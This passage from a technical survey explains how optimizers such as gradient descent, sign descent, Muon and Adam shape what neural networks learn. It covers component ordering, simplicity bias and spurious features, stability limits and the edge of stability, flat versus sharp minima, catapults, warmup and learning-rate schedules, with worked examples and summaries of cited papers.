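Gradient descent learns the strong component while the weak one has barely changed. The loss drops from 50.5 to about 0.5 by time 0.8, then stays near 0.5 until about time 3. During this plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Spectral descent has no such plateau. It finishes learning the weak component at time 0.99, when it has learned only a tenth of the strong one.

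Both optimizers end at the same function in this problem, so the order matters only if training stops early. In problems with redundant features, such as the two-weight problem, the order can also change the final function. The derivation assumes that the starting weights are aligned with the components. Gradient descent tends to produce this alignment from small random weights. Muon didn't produce it in the paper's simulations of a linear form of attention, but it still learned all the components at the same time.

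There is no comparable derivation for Adam with full matrices, because Adam scales each weight separately, which mixes the components. But if the matrices are diagonal, sign descent, the simplest version of Adam, is the same rule as spectral descent, so it also lacks gradient descent's ordering.

### How noise restores the order

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, point out that all this assumes full-batch gradients. If sign descent is run on one weight whose true gradient is 1, with noise of standard deviation 10, the noisy gradient has the right sign in about 54% of steps and the wrong sign in 46%, so the average step is 0.08. If the true gradient is 2, the sign is right in 58% of steps and the average step is 0.16. Every step has the same size, but the average step is again proportional to the gradient.

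Jacobs and Burkholz apply this argument to spectral descent and obtain the growth law in the table's last row. Strong components are again learned first, but the stages overlap much more than under gradient descent. Adding layers separates the stages further. The proof assumes that noise is equally large in all directions, which isn't true of minibatch noise. They suggest this is one reason their theory predicts weaker delays than their simulations show.

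Noise can also change which solution training reaches. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 20-layer diagonal linear network on a problem whose true solution had only five nonzero coefficients. Full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss but found a dense, wrong solution. With small batches or artificial noise, it found the sparse one.

The evidence from realistic models is weaker. It is based on effective rank, which measures how many directions contribute substantially to a matrix. In a vision transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet photographs, smaller batches gave lower effective ranks, as the theory predicts. A language model with 162 million parameters showed the same trend, but quadrupling the batch size raised its total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% if the learning rate rose in proportion.

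### Straight and bent boundaries

Linear networks can't show whether an optimizer affects the shape of a decision boundary. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a layer of ReLU units whose outgoing weights are fixed at +1 or −1. In one example, negative inputs cluster around (−0.375, 0) and positive inputs around two points, (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The first coordinate separates most of the data by itself. The second also helps, but only through its absolute value, so a linear rule can't use it. The best rule is roughly to predict positive when 2x₁ + |x₂| > 0.

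Gradient descent turned every unit towards the first axis, so the network classified inputs by the sign of x₁. Under Adam, the units with positive outgoing weights split between the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which bent the decision boundary. Vasudeva and colleagues prove both outcomes for well-chosen cluster positions, using sign descent in place of Adam. In a wide network, sign descent's rule for predicting the positive class approaches 3x₁ + |x₂| > 0. This rule correctly classifies a positive input at (−0.05, 0.3), which gradient descent's network misclassifies.

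The difference comes from the second entry of the gradient. The two positive clusters push a unit's second weight in opposite directions, and these pushes partly cancel. Gradient descent therefore takes a small step in that coordinate, and the unit turns towards the first axis. Sign descent takes equally large steps in both coordinates.

The proof uses a loss under which every example contributes equally to the gradient, however high its score. So a shrinking contribution from examples that the first coordinate already fits can't explain why gradient descent makes little use of the second. This simplicity bias has a separate source, which acts through the direction of each step.

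Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that the bent boundary gives a lower test error when the clusters are far enough apart. The gain was small in practice. With 5,000 training examples and the usual cross-entropy loss, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's. The gaps in two variations were 0.2 and 0.6 points.

### Spurious features

The gaps are larger when a pattern in the training data doesn't hold in the test data. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, as when most training photographs of waterbirds have water in the background. Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on several tasks with spurious features.

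In the first task, networks had to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. In training, every zero had a red patch in the corner and every other digit had a green one, but the test images had the colours swapped. In the second, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Accuracy for this task is for the worst group, the combination of digit and vehicle that the network classifies least accurately. The third task used strings of 50 bits. A complicated rule on eight of the bits determined the label, and one other bit predicted it strongly but imperfectly.

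| Task | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Vehicles, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Vehicles, worst group, last layer retrained | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Bit strings, test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Adam did better than SGD throughout, and it also had higher worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks, two with images and two with text. But on the vehicle data, both networks mostly relied on the digit when it disagreed with the vehicle. Retraining only the SGD network's last layer, on data with equal numbers from each group, raised its accuracy from 0.8% to 71%, a far larger gain than switching to Adam gave. The SGD network had therefore already learned a good deal about vehicles, but its last layer had barely used that information.

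*To Use or not to Use Muon* describes a case with the opposite result. The training images were handwritten digits with one added bright pixel, whose position also indicated the label. Either the digit or the pixel alone was enough to predict every training label. When the pixel in the test images indicated the wrong label, a small convolutional network trained with SGD still predicted the correct digit more often than the pixel's label, while one trained with Muon more often predicted the pixel's label. Adam could also do worse than SGD.

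This result reversed when the pixel was brighter, with SGD ahead at low intensities and Muon ahead at high ones. The measure was each network's best accuracy, at any point in training, on images without the pixel. The same switch occurred when only 90% or 95% of training images had the pixel, but there accuracy was measured on images with a misleading pixel.

The linear theory suggests that gradient descent learns a handwritten digit before a dim pixel because the pixel is a weaker component, even though it is much easier to describe. Brightening the pixel makes it the stronger component, so gradient descent learns it first. Muon learns the two together in either case, which is an improvement only if SGD would have learned the wrong one first. Muon did this with batches of just 64 images, so minibatch noise evidently doesn't always restore gradient descent's ordering.

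Two details limit how far the experiment applies to practice. First, someone could stop at the best accuracy reached during training only if they already had test images without the pixel to tell them when to stop. Second, both networks had learned both features, since simple classifiers fitted to each network's last hidden layer could recover the digit and the pixel. As with the vehicles, the optimizer changed how much the output depended on each feature.

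### Structure shared across tasks

Learning strong components first can also help a network find one rule that covers many cases. *To Use or not to Use Muon* tests this with a linear network in which seven input sources and seven output destinations share one hidden layer. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network must always produce the same four output vectors. Training covered 14 of the 49 source-destination pairings, and the hidden layer was large enough to handle each of them separately.

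SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training pairings perfectly. SGD's network also answered the other 35 correctly, while spectral descent's got most of them wrong. In SGD's solution, the hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4, just enough for the four numbers.

According to the paper, a hidden direction used by many pairings becomes a strong component because it receives gradient from all of them. Gradient descent therefore learns it before directions that serve a single pairing, and the shared solution has removed most of the loss by the time those directions would be learned. Orthogonalization removes the advantage a direction gets from being shared.

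The paper also describes small transformers trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed skips. They were trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested on a skip of −2. The transformer trained with SGD did nearly as well on −2 as on 2, but those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did not.

This second result also appeared with three or four attention heads per layer instead of two, and with a different skip held out. But SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization, or added fully connected layers, all of which language models normally use. SGD also did worse when the attention heads had a lower rank. The experiment shows that the choice of optimizer can determine whether a transformer finds a shared rule, but it gives little reason to expect SGD to find one in a standard language model.

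In a further run, AdamW updated the attention heads one after another, and the transformer did better on the unseen skip. This supports the idea that order is the cause, although the improvement depended heavily on the learning rate. Introducing the training skips in stages didn't help Muon.

### Why other tests favour Muon

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran larger experiments in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to classify ImageNet images, and two language models, with 124 million and 354 million parameters, on web text. They tuned the learning rate and schedule separately for each optimizer and kept the training budget the same.

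They then tested the image classifiers on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs, and the language models on text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result on all four models, though SGD was slightly ahead on two of the four kinds of image damage for the convolutional network. To test transfer, they froze the image networks and trained new linear classifiers on top for satellite images, food, flowers and cars. Muon's features matched or beat the others in all eight combinations of network and task. The language models trained with Muon also did better after further training on instruction data, which used Adam in every case.

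The two papers largely agree about what Muon does but disagree about whether it is desirable. Ruan and colleagues found that networks trained with Muon spread their hidden representations over more directions. In the vision transformer, the effective rank averaged across layers was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. Ruan and colleagues take this as a sign of rich features, whereas *To Use or not to Use Muon* takes a high effective rank in the seven-source task as a sign of memorization. Neither interpretation holds in general, because whether extra directions help depends on what the test requires. SGD's rank was also higher than Adam's, which doesn't fit easily with a simple ranking in which SGD always learns the simplest solution.

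Whether it helps to learn weak components early depends on the task. In a small model in Ruan and colleagues' paper, every class has a feature that it shares with a group, such as being a dog, and a feature of its own, such as being a beagle. If these features have equal size and each group has ten classes, directions that separate groups are about 3.3 times as strong as those that separate classes within a group. Muon learns both kinds at more equal rates. At the same training loss, it has a larger average margin than Adam, and a larger one than gradient descent unless the loss is extremely small. Learning the weak components early is an advantage here because the right answer depends on them, whereas in the seven-source task they were a way of memorizing pairings.

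The choice of tests and baselines therefore explains most of the disagreement. Blur and typing errors damage some features and leave others usable, which favours a network that relies on many. New tasks may need features that mattered little for the original labels. Ruan and colleagues didn't test spurious features or unseen combinations of familiar parts, where *To Use or not to Use Muon* found problems. They also left SGD out of the language experiments because it trains language models poorly, so those results compare Muon only with Adam, which also failed the counting test.

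Some of Muon's lead may also come from its speed. With equal budgets, a faster optimizer can reach a lower loss, and a better language model will usually predict misspelled text better too. The theory compares optimizers at equal loss, but the main experiments compare them at equal budget. A direct test would be to train the same networks to equal loss with each optimizer, then measure their robustness to corruption, transfer performance and reliance on spurious features.

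### When a simplicity bias helps

A simplicity bias helps when the strongest pattern in the training data also holds elsewhere, as with the digit beside a dim pixel and the rule shared by seven sources. The bias leads to a shortcut when a spurious feature is stronger or easier to use, as with the bright pixel and the digits placed above vehicles. It can also hurt when there is no spurious feature, if good predictions need several weak features. Vasudeva and colleagues note that a simplicity bias can improve accuracy on data like the training data, and they don't claim that Adam's richer features are always better.

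Training loss doesn't distinguish these cases when both features fit the training data. The researchers distinguished them by building test images in which the features indicated different labels. Someone choosing an optimizer for a real dataset would need similar examples, and could also use them to retrain the last layer, which made the larger difference in the vehicle task.

Changing the activation function can also adjust the simplicity bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built on findings that trace this bias to ReLU activations. They identified several tasks where it is a poor fit and learned replacement activation functions that performed better. ReLU can't be the only source of the bias, since gradient descent also learns strong components first in networks with no activation function.

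## Step size, gradient noise and flat minima

Many of the results so far assume very small steps. With larger steps, the learning rate itself rules out some solutions, because an optimizer can't stay at a minimum that curves too sharply for its step size. Minibatch noise rules out others, and both effects favour flatter minima. Many researchers have suspected that flat minima also do better on new data, but the evidence for this separate claim is much weaker.

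### The stability limit

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) xₜ

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η. Above this limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With many weights, the same rule holds along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent can stay at a minimum only if its sharpness is below 2/η.

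Suppose a loss has one minimum with curvature 5 and another with curvature 50. A learning rate of 0.1 puts the limit on stable curvature at 20. Each step near the flatter minimum halves the displacement from it, while each step near the sharper one multiplies the displacement by −4, so a displacement of 0.001 grows past 1 in magnitude in five steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200 and gradient descent can settle in either minimum, depending on where it starts and what path it takes.

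At a low learning rate, the limit allows both sharp and flat minima, but Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, found a more regular pattern than a mixture of the two. They trained two small networks with full-batch gradient descent, one on 1,000 photographs of clothing and the other on 1,000 photographs of airplanes and cars. The table gives the average sharpness at the end of training.

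| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, clothing | Sharpness, airplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

In all but one case, training ended close to the sharpest minimum that the learning rate allowed, even though flatter minima existed and training at higher learning rates reached them. Wu, Ma and E guessed that sharp minima are more common than flat ones, but later work on the path of training, described below, offers a better explanation.

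### Minibatch noise as a second filter

If a network fits every example perfectly at a minimum, each example's own gradient is zero there, and so is the minibatch noise. The noise returns as soon as the weights move away. Suppose example i has curvature aᵢ, and write a for the mean of these curvatures and s for their standard deviation. SGD with one example per step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηaᵢ, a different number each time. On average, the squared distance changes by a factor of (1 − ηa)² + η²s². With B examples per step, the curvatures partly average out, and the condition for stability becomes

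(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B ≤ 1

This form assumes the batch is a small fraction of the dataset. In the exact version, the noise term is zero when the batch contains every example.

If four in every thirteen examples have a curvature of 32.5 and the rest have none, then a = 10 and s = 15. With a step size of η = 0.1, full-batch gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step because 1 − ηa = 0. SGD with one example per step never gets closer, because an example with no curvature leaves x where it is and one with curvature 32.5 multiplies it by −2.25. The left side of the condition is 2.25 (matching the multiplier's size only by coincidence), so the minimum is unstable. With four examples per step, the left side is 0.56 and the minimum is stable.

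The condition implies two simpler ones, a ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √B/η. A higher learning rate lowers both limits, but a smaller batch lowers only the second. SGD can therefore leave a minimum with low average curvature if a few examples have very high curvature there. In the airplanes-and-cars network with a learning rate of 0.01, s was about 350 after full-batch training and about 100 with batches of four, below the limit of 200 for that batch size.

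Smaller batches also led to lower sharpness in the ordinary sense, which this theory doesn't require. This happened because a and s were roughly proportional across the networks that Wu, Ma and E trained, a pattern they observed but didn't derive.

They also tested the condition directly. They used full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 to bring a network to a minimum where s was 51.7, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. With batches of 100, the limit on s is 100 and the weights stayed at the minimum, but with batches of four, the limit is 20 and the weights left within a few steps and settled somewhere flatter. The speed of the escape supports the stability account, because noise would take exponentially long to push the weights out of a stable minimum by chance.

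The analysis is restricted to the squared loss, because with cross-entropy an example's curvature shrinks as its score grows, so a fixed learning rate that was once too high can become stable. It also requires every example's gradient to be zero at the minimum. That doesn't happen in language models, so the gradient noise never stops and the condition doesn't apply as it stands.

### The edge of stability

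Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked sharpness throughout full-batch training in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. Their results help explain why sharpness ends so close to the limit. As long as gradient descent is stable, sharpness tends to keep rising, which they called progressive sharpening. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to rule out instability, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. They didn't know why this happens, and the later papers discussed here don't explain it either.

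At ordinary learning rates, sharpness reaches 2/η well before training ends. The weights then start to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, and the loss briefly rises. On a true quadratic, the oscillations would grow forever. In a neural network, sharpness stops rising and hovers at or just above 2/η, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. This regime is called the edge of stability. In one run that had reached the edge, researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit, so the learning rate had evidently been holding it down.

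A small enough learning rate avoids the edge of stability but makes training slow. One small network needed 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a higher one. For standard networks on CIFAR-10, the difference is so large that the stable rate is impractical.

A loss with two weights shows why the oscillations don't grow forever:

L(x, S) = ½Sx² − cS

The weight S is also the curvature in the x direction, and the small positive constant c represents progressive sharpening. The gradient is Sx for x and ½x² − c for S. While x is near zero, S rises by about ηc per step. Once S passes 2/η, x flips sign at every step and grows. The updates to x alternate in sign and largely cancel, but x² is positive whatever the sign of x, so S starts to fall as soon as x² exceeds 2c. When S drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again. Since S ends each cycle about where it began, x²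 must average about 2c.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, extend this reasoning to whole networks. If the weights sit a distance x from their average position w, along the direction u of greatest curvature, the gradient there is approximately

∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w)

where S(w) is the sharpness. The middle term produces the oscillation and averages to zero. The last term doesn't, so each step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Averaging over the oscillations gives a smooth path, the central flow:

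dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average of x². The central flow uses the only value of σ² that keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η. In the two-weight example, σ² is 2c. The oscillations therefore act like a penalty on sharpness, just strong enough to cancel progressive sharpening. When the sharpness is below 2/η, there is no penalty, and the central flow reduces to gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. A full version of the central flow handles several directions that oscillate at once.

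The learning rate therefore has little effect on which solution training finds until sharpness reaches the limit. Before that, two runs of gradient descent with the same starting weights but different learning rates follow nearly the same path at different speeds. The run with the higher learning rate has the lower limit, so it leaves the shared path at a lower sharpness. In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01, sharpness reached the limit after about 2,900 steps. From then on, the real weights stayed close to the central flow and moved steadily away from gradient flow.

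The derivation of the central flow is informal, and the main evidence for it is how accurately it predicts real training runs. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously explains, for one simple function, why training ends with sharpness just below 2/η. Both results are for full-batch gradient descent. With minibatches, sharpness doesn't settle at any particular value, though larger steps and smaller batches still keep it lower.

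### Why Adam can stay at sharper points

Adam averages gradients before it takes a step, which raises the stability limit. At the limit, a weight flips between x and −x, so its gradient also changes sign at every step. Most of this alternating gradient cancels in Adam's running average, leaving a fraction (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) of its size. With β₁ = 0.9 that is 1/19, so the curvature can reach 38/η before the weight becomes unstable, 19 times the limit of 2/η under gradient descent.

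Adam divides each weight's step by √v + ε, so this limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, which is the ordinary Hessian with each row divided by the corresponding weight's √v + ε. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* that in full-batch training this eigenvalue typically rises to about 38/η and stays there. Seven other adaptive optimizers, including AdamW, also settled near their own limits. The eigenvalue stayed lower in minibatch training, especially with small batches.

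With a learning rate of 0.001, Adam is unstable when the preconditioned curvature exceeds 38,000. If a single weight has curvature 1,000 and its √v is 0.1, the preconditioned curvature is 10,000 and Adam is stable. If smaller gradients let √v fall to 0.02, the preconditioned curvature rises to 50,000 and Adam becomes unstable, although the loss surface is the same.

Gradient descent can regain stability only by moving to a flatter region. Adam can also regain it through its preconditioner, because oscillations produce large gradients, which raise v and lower the preconditioned curvature. In the 2022 experiments with small learning rates, the preconditioned sharpness stayed near its limit while the ordinary sharpness kept climbing. When Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues froze v partway through training, ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising once training reached the edge of stability. This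 is good evidence that Adam can enter sharper regions because its preconditioner keeps changing.

At a higher learning rate, Adam also moved to flatter regions when it became unstable, similar to the catapult effect described in the next section. The researchers suggest that the outcome depends on how fast v adapts compared with how fast the weights move. Consistent with this, an image classifier trained with Adam ended at a sharper point when either the learning rate or β₂ was low.

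So Adam doesn't always find sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum, which can end at a sharper point if its learning rate is low and Adam's is high. But when the two took the same number of steps to train a network, Adam's solution was sharper. The later work on central flows found that RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, also steers towards lower curvature while it adapts its step sizes. Adaptive optimizers therefore have some bias against sharpness, but they constrain it less than gradient descent does.

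Adam can also approach a minimum and then move away from it. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran it on the loss ½θ², which has curvature 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate below 2. Adam, with a far lower rate, approached the minimum, but √v shrank with the gradients, which raised η/√v. The loss spiked when this ratio reached about 38. The researchers attribute severe spikes to a lag in v, which can keep falling after the gradients have started to grow.

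Only ε can stop this. As v goes to zero, the preconditioned curvature approaches λ/ε, so a minimum is permanently stable only if λ is below 38ε/η. For ε = 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001, that limit is 0.00038. At a constant learning rate, Adam will therefore hover around most minima instead of settling. Slingshots, the repeating late spikes covered in a later section, may have another cause. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trace them to rounding errors in the loss calculation.

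### Do flat minima generalize better?

None of this shows that flat minima are better than sharp ones. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues say they don't claim any connection between sharpness and generalization.

The usual argument that flat minima generalize better is that the loss on new data has roughly the same shape as the training loss but is slightly shifted. If the shift is 0.1, the loss rises by ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 0.025 at the minimum with curvature 5, and by 0.25 at the one with curvature 50. Another argument is that the weights at a flat minimum can be rounded without raising the loss much, so they take less information to describe and are in that sense simpler.

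The idea owes much of its influence to *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2017), which found that large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy than small ones. The escape experiments by Wu, Ma and E also support the idea. On a task with some random training labels, test accuracy rose from 71.4% at the starting minimum to 72.4% after SGD with batches of four, and to 72.7% after gradient descent with three times the learning rate. With clean labels, the gains were at most 0.7 points. Wu, Ma and E also constructed an example in which the flatter solution does worse.

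In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the more basic objection that one can often change a network's sharpness without changing its function. The hidden unit from the first section, for example, computes the same function with weights 2 and 3 as with 20 and 0.3. Suppose the unit trains on one example, with input 1 and target 6, and the loss is half the squared error. The sharpness at a perfect fit is then the sum of the two squared weights, which is 13 for the first version and about 400 for the second. A learning rate of 0.1 has a sharpness limit of 20, so training can settle at the first version but not at the second.

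This also weakens the link between large steps and better solutions. If the weights are u and v and the current error is r, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r². An oscillating error therefore brings the two weights closer in size, which lowers the sharpness at a perfect fit, even though every perfect fit with positive weights computes the same function. Some of the flattening that a high learning rate causes in real networks may also leave the function unchanged.

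One remedy is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights. For the outgoing weight in the example, the curvature is the square of the incoming weight. Multiplying this curvature by the square of the outgoing weight gives 4 × 9 = 36 for the first version and 400 × 0.09 = 36 for the second. In 2021, Petzka and colleagues defined a measure of this kind for a whole layer and called it relative flatness. Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter solution.

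Even after correcting for scale, however, flatter minima did not perform better in general. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested several scale-corrected measures of sharpness, focusing on transformers. The measures predicted test performance poorly and correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper models did better on test data from a different distribution. Stability limits make the link with the learning rate unsurprising. If a higher learning rate lowers sharpness and also improves accuracy for some other reason, flatter models will tend to be more accurate even if flatness itself has no effect.

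Minibatch noise isn't essential for good generalization. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with full batches and matched SGD's accuracy. They had to add explicit regularization to do so, so noise may still have a useful effect in ordinary training, but one that other methods can reproduce.

### More data, and direct intervention

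Most of these studies compare networks trained on the same data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, varied the amount of data instead. They trained one network on 60 handwritten digits and another on 60,000, then compared how flat the two were on the loss for the 60 digits alone. To measure flatness, they moved the weights in random directions, scaled to the sizes of the network's weights, and recorded how far they could go before the loss passed a threshold. (They combine these distances into an estimate of the minimum's volume, which a later section takes up.)

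Both networks fitted the 60 digits, but the one trained on 60,000 was much sharper by this measure. It was also more accurate on new digits, at about 98% versus 68%. So even a tiny dataset can have sharp solutions that generalize well, but training on that dataset doesn't reach them.

The result doesn't make sharpness desirable, since adding wrongly labelled training examples also led to sharper solutions, and those were worse on new data. When Fan, Sandlund and Ko kept the dataset fixed and varied the batch size, flatter solutions tended to be more accurate. The same was true of sharpness-aware minimization, which lowers the highest loss in a neighbourhood of the weights, although its gains were modest. These fixed-data comparisons are the relevant ones for choosing an optimizer. The comparison between 60 and 60,000 digits mainly shows that flatness can't explain why more data helps.

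Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tried to settle the causal question by intervening during training. They compared relative flatness with neural collapse, a state in which a network's last hidden layer maps all examples of a class to nearly the same point and spaces the classes evenly. Both often accompany good test accuracy. When they added a term to the loss that discouraged neural collapse, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was as accurate and as flat as one trained without the term.

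Discouraging flatness kept validation accuracy near 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 78% in the best case, and near 38% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 43%. When Han and colleagues removed the term partway through a CIFAR-10 run, accuracy rose sharply. The measure of relative flatness fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but "necessary" in the title overstates the result. An accuracy of 60% on ten classes is far above chance, so the networks generalized fairly well without being flat. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from a conflict between the added term and the cross-entropy loss, since the term is effective only while the network is unsure of its predictions. The recovery wasn't due to the removal alone, because the researchers also applied standard regularization afterwards.

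Relative flatness also has a scale problem when the loss is cross-entropy. In a two-class classifier with one weight and an input of 1, raising the weight from 2 to 10 lowers the measure from 0.42 to 0.0045, because the curvature of the loss nearly vanishes once the classifier is confident. The predicted label does not change. A drop in the measure can therefore come from greater confidence or from a better solution.

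The two 2025 papers also report conflicting results on grokking. In a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, Han and colleagues saw relative flatness improve sharply just as test accuracy began to rise. Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained a network with one hidden layer on similar problems and found that the region of low training loss around the weights shrank steadily as accuracy improved. Besides using different networks, Han and colleagues measured the curvature at a single layer, while Fan, Sandlund and Ko measured how far all the weights could move. Both findings could be right, in which case whether the solution gets flatter or sharper during grokking depends on the measure.

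Han and colleagues note that encouraging flatness doesn't improve accuracy much, even though discouraging it does harm. They take this as support for the view that SGD already favours flat minima. The stability results don't establish that for relative flatness, because they limit only ordinary sharpness. The two versions of the hidden unit differed in ordinary sharpness by a factor of about 30, but the relative measure was 36 for both. A learning rate high enough to exclude the sharper version would therefore not have changed the relative flatness, which is the kind Han and colleagues consider necessary.

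## What the learning-rate schedule changes

The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum training can settle in, and this limit changes with the rate. Two runs with the same optimizer could therefore reach different solutions if their schedules differ. Evidence suggests that the high-rate phase can determine which region of weight space a network ends up in. The final decay mostly moves the weights to lower loss within that region, but to a sharper point, which matters for later fine-tuning or compression.

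### Catapults and warmup

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied learning rates that are too high for the starting weights. In its smallest version, their model multiplies its input by two weights, u and v. The only training example has input 1 and target 0, so the output is f = uv and the loss is ½f². Let λ = u² + v², which is the sharpness once the model fits the example. A step of gradient descent replaces u by u − ηfv and v by v − ηfu, and multiplying out gives two exact rules:

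f → f(1 − ηλ + η²f²)

λ → λ + ηf²(ηλ − 4)

While f is small, the usual stability limit applies, so f grows in size if ηλ is above 2. But as long as ηλ is below 4, λ falls, and it falls faster as f² grows. The output can't grow without bound while λ is falling, because the size of uv is at most half of u² + v². The table starts from f = 1 and λ = 30 with a learning rate of 0.1, so ηλ starts at 3.

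| Step | f | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 30.0 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 1.98 | 29.9 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 7.53 | 29.5 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 24.4 | 27.9 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 41.5 | 22.0 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 5.77 | 7.1 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.94 | 3.3 |
| 7 | −0.94 | 0.44 | 2.6 |

The larger learning rate produces the catapult effect, in which the loss rises about 80-fold before it collapses, and λ settles near 1.8. With a learning rate of 0.05, ηλ starts at 1.5, the loss falls from the first step, and λ ends at about 29.8. Both runs end with uv = 0, so they learn the same function, and the flatter minimum is no better.

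In a network with n hidden units, the terms containing f² carry a factor of 1/n, so f has to grow much larger before λ changes noticeably, which takes a number of steps proportional to log n. Wide networks of this kind have a catapult at learning rates between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and diverge above 4/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same pattern in deep ReLU networks, except that the upper boundary was near 12/λ₀. The loss rose for fewer than ten steps. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) extends the analysis to the logistic loss, where the effect depends on how separable the data are.

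Whether catapults improve accuracy is less clear. When every run had the same number of steps, image classifiers did best with initial rates in the catapult range. But a very low rate barely changes the weights in that many steps. To control for this, Lewkowycz and colleagues gave each run the same product of steps and learning rate. A small convolutional network then had the same accuracy at every rate up to the maximum, and its accuracy was unrelated to its curvature. A larger residual network still did best in the catapult range once they lowered every run's rate to the same final value. Both networks used the squared loss.

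A learning rate of 0.15 would make the two-weight model diverge if used from the start, because ηλ would be 4.5. After the seven steps in the table, λ has fallen to 2.6, so the same rate is safe. Warmup works in a similar but gentler way. According to *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), the rising rate crosses the stability limit repeatedly, and each crossing sets off an instability that lowers the sharpness. In some networks sharpness also falls early on its own, so a long warmup may depend little on these instabilities. Longer warmups make the instabilities weaker and allow a higher peak rate without divergence. This suggests that warmup affects the final solution mainly by making higher peak rates possible.

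### While the rate stays high

Image classifiers trained with a high initial learning rate often trail those trained with a lower one, then overtake them on validation accuracy after the rate drops. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) reports a CIFAR-10 run in which a network that started at 0.1 trailed one that started at 0.01 on both training and validation accuracy for 60 passes through the data, then overtook it on validation accuracy once its rate dropped.

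Li and colleagues explain this by the order in which the networks learn two patterns. One is a linear signal buried in noise, which a simple rule can use but which takes many examples to learn accurately. The other is clean but nonlinear. It consists of three nearly identical directions, the middle one labeled positive and the outer two negative. A network can memorize these from few examples, but no linear rule separates the positive direction from the negative ones.

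Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, of which 2,000 contain only the linear pattern, 2,000 only the nonlinear one and 6,000 both. With a low learning rate, the network quickly memorizes the nonlinear pattern, which lets it fit the 8,000 examples that contain it. It must then learn the noisy linear pattern from the remaining 2,000. With a high rate, noise in the updates prevents the network from retaining the fine distinction between the three directions. It first learns the linear pattern from all 8,000 examples that contain it, then learns the nonlinear one after the rate drops. Both networks fit the training data, but the one that started with a high rate does better on new examples that contain only the linear pattern.

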